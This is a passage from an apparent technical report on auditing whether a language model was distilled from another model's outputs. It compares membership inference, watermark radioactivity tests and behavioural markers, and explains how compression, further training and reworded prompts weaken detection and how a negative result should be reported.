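A membership test that is nearly useless for one text can therefore produce a clear result for a collection. Pooling also magnifies any other difference between the groups. Suppose the comparison texts are slightly harder to predict, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the suspect trained on neither group. The test would wrongly flag the suspect 28 percent of the time with 1,260 texts per group, and almost every time with 10,000.

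A model provider can produce closely matched comparison texts, which a newspaper or a novelist may have trouble finding. For each stored prompt, it can generate a second answer from the same version of the teacher with the same settings, and never release it. If the suspect did not train on the sold answers, each answer in a pair is equally likely to have the lower loss.

The null rate is then exactly 50 percent, so the auditor doesn't need to test models that weren't distilled from the teacher. If the sold answer had the lower loss in 66 of 100 pairs, the p-value would be 0.0009. The design would also work for answers harvested before the provider had a watermark, as long as the provider had stored them and could still run the old model.

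It is unclear how much power this design would have. Training on one answer also makes similar answers to the same prompt more likely, which would narrow the gap within each pair. The AUC of 0.826 comes from comparisons between unrelated texts, so it probably overstates what an auditor could achieve here. The design also still needs the suspect's token probabilities. If the auditor had only text and an AUC of 0.571, the test would need about 1,400 texts in total. Niu and colleagues need 960 requests for a 32-word text, so 1,400 texts of that length would take more than 1.3 million requests, and most answers are far longer.

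### Detecting distillation without a marker

Two recent methods look for the teacher's influence in general, instead of for particular training texts.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the auditor has the student's weights and can query several candidate teachers, but has none of the training data. The method therefore creates its own inputs. For an image classifier, it trains a generator to produce images that the student classifies with confidence and that match statistics stored in the student's weights. It then gives these images to the student and each candidate, and picks the candidate whose outputs agree most closely with the student's as the teacher.

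This improved the accuracy of identifying the teacher over the strongest earlier methods by 59.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 71.2 percent on ImageNet, two standard image collections, and by 20 percent for text-to-image models. Shi and colleagues did not test language models. Their way of creating images relies on batch normalisation, which large language models generally don't use, so an auditor would need another source of inputs.

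Rawat and colleagues developed their method for language models. It needs an earlier version R of the suspect S, such as the base model before fine-tuning. The auditor collects answers from each candidate teacher and scores every answer y to prompt x by

f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

This is the same subtraction as in membership inference, but the texts are new answers that the suspect was not trained on. A high score means the suspect writes more like that teacher than its earlier version did.

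Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.9 on teacher A's answers and 0.8 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's losses were 1.4 and 1.0. The suspect's loss is lower on B's answers, but it has fallen by 0.5 on A's and only 0.2 on B's, so the method identifies A as the teacher. The researchers tested this on 19 students trained on answers from three teachers, using a pool of four candidates. Subtracting the suspect's loss from the earlier version's identified the right teacher every time. The suspect's loss alone never did so for two of the three teachers.

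Rawat and colleagues also tested seven publicly released students against ten candidate teachers, and the method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the method to rank the correct teacher first.

Choosing the best match from a list is easier than deciding whether any distillation took place, because some candidate always ranks first. To conclude that it did, the researchers require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a clear margin, which they set using students with known teachers. They also require the same result from two different sets of prompts.

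With a margin set using other students of the same three teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students. It detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the test flagged none of the remaining candidates.

The test was less reliable with an unfamiliar teacher. When the researchers set the margin without using any of a teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the list of candidates, the test identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. In a real audit, each of these would be a false accusation against a developer that had distilled from a different company.

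The method also depends on having the teacher's reasoning and a suitable earlier version of the suspect to use as a reference. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public students. Outsiders would face this problem with any teacher that hides its reasoning, though the provider could supply the hidden text for an audit. For one student that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the method missed GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher every time when the reference was a version without that training.

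Rawat and colleagues' method needs the suspect model's token probabilities, so it is unsuitable for a service that returns only text, although they call it black-box. It also can't distinguish a teacher from other models that write similarly. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, it ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among the candidate teachers. The release dates are consistent with that ranking, but the researchers treat the result as preliminary because the candidates may have trained on one another's outputs.

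### Is the rate test's query budget really smaller?

Yang and colleagues argue that their test, which uses 561 replies, needs fewer queries than membership inference and radioactive data. They give no measurements for this comparison, and whether it holds depends on which version of each method they mean.

The claim is right about membership inference from text alone. Niu and colleagues needed about 237,000 requests for a benchmark of 240 short texts, roughly 420 times as many as the rate test needed. A single 32-word text took more requests than the whole rate test.

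The gap is smaller when measured in generated text. Each of the 237,000 requests returned one word, whereas the rate test's 561 replies could contain up to 574,000 tokens in total. But each request had to include the preceding text, and two thirds also included seven example texts, bringing the input to roughly 40 million words. The requests cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or between about 30 cents and $1.10 per text. A company could afford that, but the suspect's operator could easily notice hundreds of thousands of similar requests.

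If the auditor can read token probabilities, the claim is wrong for a single text and doubtful for a collection. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method that runs each text once through the suspect and once through a reference model, while an earlier method needs about 42 runs per text. At an AUC of 0.826, a pooled test would need to score 52 texts if the distiller had used all the candidate texts, but about 5,100 if it had used a tenth of them. Most of the work in the strongest methods is training the reference models, which requires no queries to the suspect.

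The comparison with radioactivity is also mixed. Sander and colleagues' text-only test from 2024 took around 10,000 queries, which supports the claim. But with a short context window, Chang and colleagues' gradient test detected every student from about 110 long replies, which is a fifth as many queries as the rate test but a similar number of tokens.

The figure of 561 also leaves out the survey of innocent models. Dataset inference with unsold answers and the gradient test with decoy keys don't need that survey.

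The strongest argument for the rate test is therefore that it needs only ordinary replies and anyone can check the count. The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | Access to the suspect | What the auditor must hold | Queries or tokens | Source of the null | Must the provider act beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate test for closing questions | Text | Marker definition and test prompts | 561 replies as published; 63 if the rates are far apart | Innocent models | Yes, plant the habit |
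| Pairing planted in reasoning | Text | Trigger and target | 5 to 20 queries | Innocent models | Yes, rewrite the traces |
| Radioactivity, token test | Text | Key and similar watermarked text | About 10,000 queries, 1.5 million tokens | Random key | Yes, watermark the answers |
| Radioactivity, gradient test | Text | Teacher answers under the real key and decoys | About 110 to 1,900 long replies | Decoy keys | Yes, watermark the answers |
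| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Candidate texts and reference models | One scoring run per text | Texts or models known to be clean | No, but it must have stored the answers |
| Membership inference from text | Text | Candidate texts, plus known or synthetic members and non-members | About 960 requests per 32 words | Texts known to be clean | No, but it must have stored the answers |
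| Dataset inference | Token probabilities | Candidate texts and matching unused texts | Dozens to over 100,000 scored texts | The unused texts | No, but it must have stored the answers |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Token probabilities | Earlier version and answers from candidate teachers | About 200 prompts per set, with one scored answer per candidate | Students with known teachers | No |
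| Comparison using synthetic inputs | Weights | Access to candidate teachers | No queries to a hosted service | Other candidate teachers | No |

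## Why can a distilled model pass the audit?

A distilled model passes when its replies contain too little of the marker for the auditor to rule out chance. The student may have picked up little of the marker, lost most of it in later training, or kept it only on subjects the auditor did not ask about. An innocent model passes too, so the auditor cannot tell from a pass which of these cases applies.

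How much a negative result should lower suspicion depends on the test's power P. If π is the probability of distillation before the test and α the false-positive rate, the probability after a negative result is

π(1 − P) / (π(1 − P) + (1 − π)(1 − α))

With a three-token window, the gradient test that Chang and colleagues developed for watermarks detected 83 percent of their maths-trained students with mathematics questions, but only 1 percent of the same students with general chat prompts. Suppose account records suggest a 50 percent chance that the suspect is a student, and the test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At these detection rates, a negative result lowers the probability to 15 percent if the test used mathematics questions, but leaves it at 50 percent if it used chat prompts.

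### Too little marked training data

A distilled model can pass the audit if the answers it was trained on had no watermark. The distiller may have collected them before the provider turned the watermark on, or from a model that doesn't use it. A student trained only on the teacher's scores, as in *Radioactive Feedback*, also can't pick up a text watermark, because its training data contains no text from the teacher.

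If the distiller did collect marked answers, detection can still depend on their share of the training data. The gradient test detected more than 90 percent of students when three quarters of the answers were marked, but did no better than chance when a tenth or less were. Chang and colleagues kept the training set at 1,900 maths solutions, using unmarked solutions from the same teacher to make up the rest. The token test detected no more than 2 percent of students at any share.

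An auditor shouldn't treat 10 percent as a general limit, because the experiment changed the number of marked solutions along with their share. It therefore can't separate the effect of having few marked solutions from the effect of having many unmarked ones. Ten percent of 1,900 solutions is only 190, whereas 10 percent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would be 1.6 million.

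Training length mattered less. The test still detected 78 percent of students trained for one pass through fully marked data instead of the usual three.

Yang and colleagues expect behavioural markers to appear less often in students that were already assistants before distillation than in the base models they used. They have not tested this, but many distillers probably start from an assistant model.

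### Auditing the wrong subject

Chang and colleagues trained 100 students on maths problems from one collection and then audited them on five kinds of prompt. For each kind, they rebuilt both tests using that kind's questions and system prompt. The table shows the share of students detected at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Audit prompts | Gradient test, 1-token window | Gradient test, 3-token window | Token test, 1-token window |
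|---|---|---|---|
| New problems from the training collection | 100% | 83% | 49% |
| MATH, a different maths collection | 74% | 38% | 49% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Programming | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| General chat | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Detection rates fell sharply even within mathematics. Distillation had raised this kind of student's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.5 to about 69 percent, yet the gradient test detected at most 14 percent of the students on those problems. The skill evidently carried over to new kinds of problem much better than the trace did. An auditor who used only school exercises as prompts therefore claims too much by reporting a negative result "on mathematics".

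The system prompt also affects detection, and none of these audits used the one the students were trained with. Chang and colleagues conclude from the first row that a new system prompt doesn't by itself prevent detection, which is true at a 1 percent false-positive rate. At a 0.1 percent rate, however, the test detected 45 percent of students with a three-token window, compared with 80 to 89 percent of similar students in their other experiments, which used the training prompt.

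A provider with records of the suspicious accounts can see which subjects the distiller asked about and choose test prompts to match. If the distiller bought transcripts from a reseller, the auditor has to guess the subjects. Testing several helps, as long as the auditor divides the allowed false-positive rate among them.

Coding is a difficult case because distillers want coding ability, and code leaves few choices for the watermark to affect. According to Anthropic, the watermark can still affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. Prompts that ask for well-commented code might therefore give an auditor more evidence, but Chang and colleagues trained no students on watermarked code, so their results can't confirm this.

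### Compression and further training

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, either by storing each weight with fewer bits or by setting the smallest weights to zero. This is a minor problem for the auditor. Chang and colleagues tried six kinds of compression, and two preserved at least 90 percent of the model's original maths accuracy. With a three-token window and a 1 percent false-positive rate, the gradient test detected 94 percent of students compressed with one of these two methods and 99 percent with the other, compared with 95 percent before compression.

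The other four reduced detection to between 25 and 82 percent, but they also cut accuracy from 71 percent to between 29 and 58 percent. Two of the four were 4-bit formats. Many 4-bit models in use work well, so results from these damaged ones don't reliably show how detectable those models would be. If a developer has published both compressed and uncompressed versions, the auditor should test the uncompressed one.

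Further training can matter far more, depending on its type. Chang and colleagues trained their students further on unmarked data, using either reinforcement learning or more supervised training. The table shows detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate. The last column is for an auditor who has both the suspect's weights and the original training answers.

| Further training | Gradient test, 1-token window | Gradient test, 3-token window | Token test, 1-token window | Weights and training answers, 3-token window |
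|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, maths | 100% | 93% | 42% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, logic puzzles | 100% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, following instructions | 100% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Supervised, maths in eight languages | 16% | 4% | 34% | 100% |
| Supervised, code and science | 1% | 1% | 15% | 95% |

Once the students had undergone supervised training on code and science, the gradient test did no better than chance. The students had not become worse at grade-school maths, so a model can pass this test and still have the skill the distiller wanted. Such training doesn't imply an attempt to hide anything, since developers routinely train a model in several stages. With a one-token window, the token test did better than the gradient test on both groups, which is another reason to run both tests.

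The reinforcement learning results are encouraging but come from very light training. This training moved the students' weights by a total distance of 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for supervised training, and changed their average accuracy on grade-school maths by at most 2.4 percentage points. Each group had only 10 to 20 students. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a three-token window, the gradient test detected only about half of the students. A commercial developer may run reinforcement learning for much longer, and these experiments don't show how much of the trace would survive.

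Behavioural markers may last longer than token-level traces. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Llama students that had learned to prefer one closing word in maths solutions chose it 43.6 and 64.9 percentage points more often than unmarked students on two sets of problems. After 1,024 steps of ordinary supervised chat training, the gaps were still 39.2 and 58.4 points. In a different student, preferences for certain solution strategies barely changed, from 15.4 points to 15.2. One likely reason is that a general preference can show up in any solution, while a token-level trace depends on particular word sequences.

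However, the researchers measured only the size of these preferences and did not repeat the full audit on the further-trained students. There was also no particular reason to expect chat training to change how a maths solution ends. Further training is more likely to change a closing question, because developers often turn a model into an assistant by training it on complete conversations, including the endings of replies. Yang and colleagues did not test their students after further training.

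### A mark that cannot be read from outside

The last column of the table above shows that a student can pass a text-only audit while its weights still contain evidence that it was trained on watermarked answers. The auditor finds this evidence by feeding the original training answers through the suspect model and checking whether its predictions favour the watermark key's tokens.

A watermark test can be extremely sensitive. In the *TextSeal* experiments, Sander and colleagues scored 1.4 to 2.2 million distinct tokens for each watermark and obtained a p-value as low as 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

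A distilled model can pass a text-only audit because it may retain traces of the teacher's answers without showing the watermark in the text it generates. Similarly, someone who learned a poem at school may never quote it, yet can supply the next word when another person reads it aloud. An auditor with the weights and the training answers can feed the model each answer and check how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. This test can detect a distilled model that the text-only audit misses, while a model that never trained on the answers would show no trace in either test.

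It is less clear that the watermark itself survives. In the main part of their paper, Chang and colleagues treat the result as evidence that it remains in the weights, since at most 5.3 percent of the movement caused by supervised training was along the watermark direction. In the appendix, they conclude more cautiously that the test shows only that the student still has its training answers memorized. When they ran the same test on text from new prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. The cautious interpretation seems right. The test detects memorization of particular answers, much as membership inference does, so it is weak evidence of a lasting general preference for the key's words.

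An outside auditor can use the test only if the suspect's weights are available and the provider has stored the answers it sold. The detection rates above are also a best case, because Chang and colleagues used the exact answers each student had trained on.

### When the prompts are reworded

A marker can also weaken before it reaches the student. Yang and colleagues automatically paraphrased their training prompts, had the teacher answer the new versions, and trained new students on the results. They then tested all the students on the same ordinary prompts.

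They divide the loss into two parts. The teacher's retention, R_T, is its marker rate on reworded prompts divided by its rate on the originals. The student's retention, R_S, is the rate of students trained on the reworded data divided by the rate of those trained on the original data. The ratio of the two is the student's own contribution:

R_rel = R_S / R_T

A value below 100 percent means that the student lost more of the marker than the teacher did.

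| Marker setting | Model | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Retained | Student's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in every answer | Teacher | 90.9% | 60.4% | 66% | – |
| | Gemma | 80.9% | 47.9% | 59% | 89% |
| | OLMo | 73.6% | 54.9% | 75% | 112% |
| | Qwen | 41.1% | 17.7% | 43% | 65% |
| Question in about 20% | Teacher | 17.9% | 11.9% | 67% | – |
| | Gemma | 15.5% | 2.2% | 14% | 21% |
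| | OLMo | 32.0% | 7.4% | 23% | 35% |
| | Qwen | 16.0% | 8.6% | 54% | 81% |

The teacher followed its hidden instruction only about two thirds as often when the prompts were reworded. A provider can detect this loss by testing its own model on unusual prompts, and could try to fix it with a better instruction, but the provider cannot observe the student's part of the loss.

The differences between families are uncertain. With a question in every answer, the three Gemma students trained on reworded data showed the marker in 34, 58 and 52 percent of replies, so random variation between training runs was large. OLMo's 112 percent has a standard deviation of 16 points, so it is consistent with no difference from the teacher.

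The losses at 20 percent density are large enough to change a verdict. The Gemma students showed the marker in about 18, 11 and 8 of 561 replies. With a null rate of 1.67 percent, an accusation requires at least 21 marked replies, so all three would pass the audit. The OLMo and Qwen students, with 31 to 53 marked replies, would all fail.

The audit would catch the Gemma students if it used a better null rate. With the rate set to about 0.23 percent, the upper limit for Gemma students trained on unmarked answers, seven marked replies in 561 are enough to flag a model. But the auditor would have to know that the suspect was built on Gemma and have suitable models for comparison that weren't trained on marked answers.

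Yang and colleagues did not test a distiller who rewrites the teacher's answers, or one who knows about the marker and tries to defeat it. They call answer rewriting the most pressing extension of their work. Researchers have found that rewriting can weaken token-level watermarks. A behavioural marker depends less on exact wording, so it might survive rewriting better, but the experiment by Yang and colleagues provides no evidence either way.

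### How to word a negative result

An audit report should say "not detected", the term *Radioactive Feedback* uses, not "clean" or "cleared". Chang and colleagues explain that a low score on another subject means "nothing was found there, not that the model is clean". Anthropic similarly warns on its support page that failing to find Claude's watermark in a passage doesn't rule out AI involvement. For example, the passage may be heavily edited or very short, or it may come from a model that did not yet have the watermark.

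The report should name the marker and state when and for which models it was active. It should also describe the subject and the prompts, including their number, language, source and any system prompt. If the auditor used a hosted service, the result applies only to that service as configured at the time, because the operator may have added instructions that change how replies end.

The reader also needs to know how weak a marker the test could have found. For a behavioural marker, this is the smallest detectable rate, meaning the lowest true rate that the test would detect with, say, 95 percent probability. With 561 replies, a null rate of 1.67 percent and a threshold of 21, it is about 5.2 percent. A report on a suspect that showed the marker in 10 replies could read:

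> We did not detect the closing-question marker that the provider used from March to June. We sent the suspect model 561 English prompts, mostly short requests for advice or explanations, with no system prompt. Ten replies showed the marker, compared with about nine expected from a model that was not distilled from the teacher. The 95 percent interval for the suspect's rate is 1.0 to 3.2 percent. The test had a 95 percent chance of detecting a rate of 5.2 percent on prompts of this kind. We did not test coding or mathematics, and the result does not cover answers collected while the marker was off.

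The auditor should not convert the smallest detectable rate into a share of the training data. That conversion assumes the marker rate rises in proportion to the share of marked answers, which was false for two of Yang and colleagues' three student families. If the assumption held, a rate of 5.2 percent would mean that about 9 percent of the training answers were marked, for a student like their Qwen models.

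A token-level watermark has no rate per reply, so the auditor has to describe the test's power differently, for example by training several students on marked answers and reporting how many the test detects. The report would also give the students' starting models, the share of marked data and any further training. For Chang and colleagues' gradient test, it would have to include both the 90 percent detection rate with mostly marked data and the near-total failure after further supervised training.
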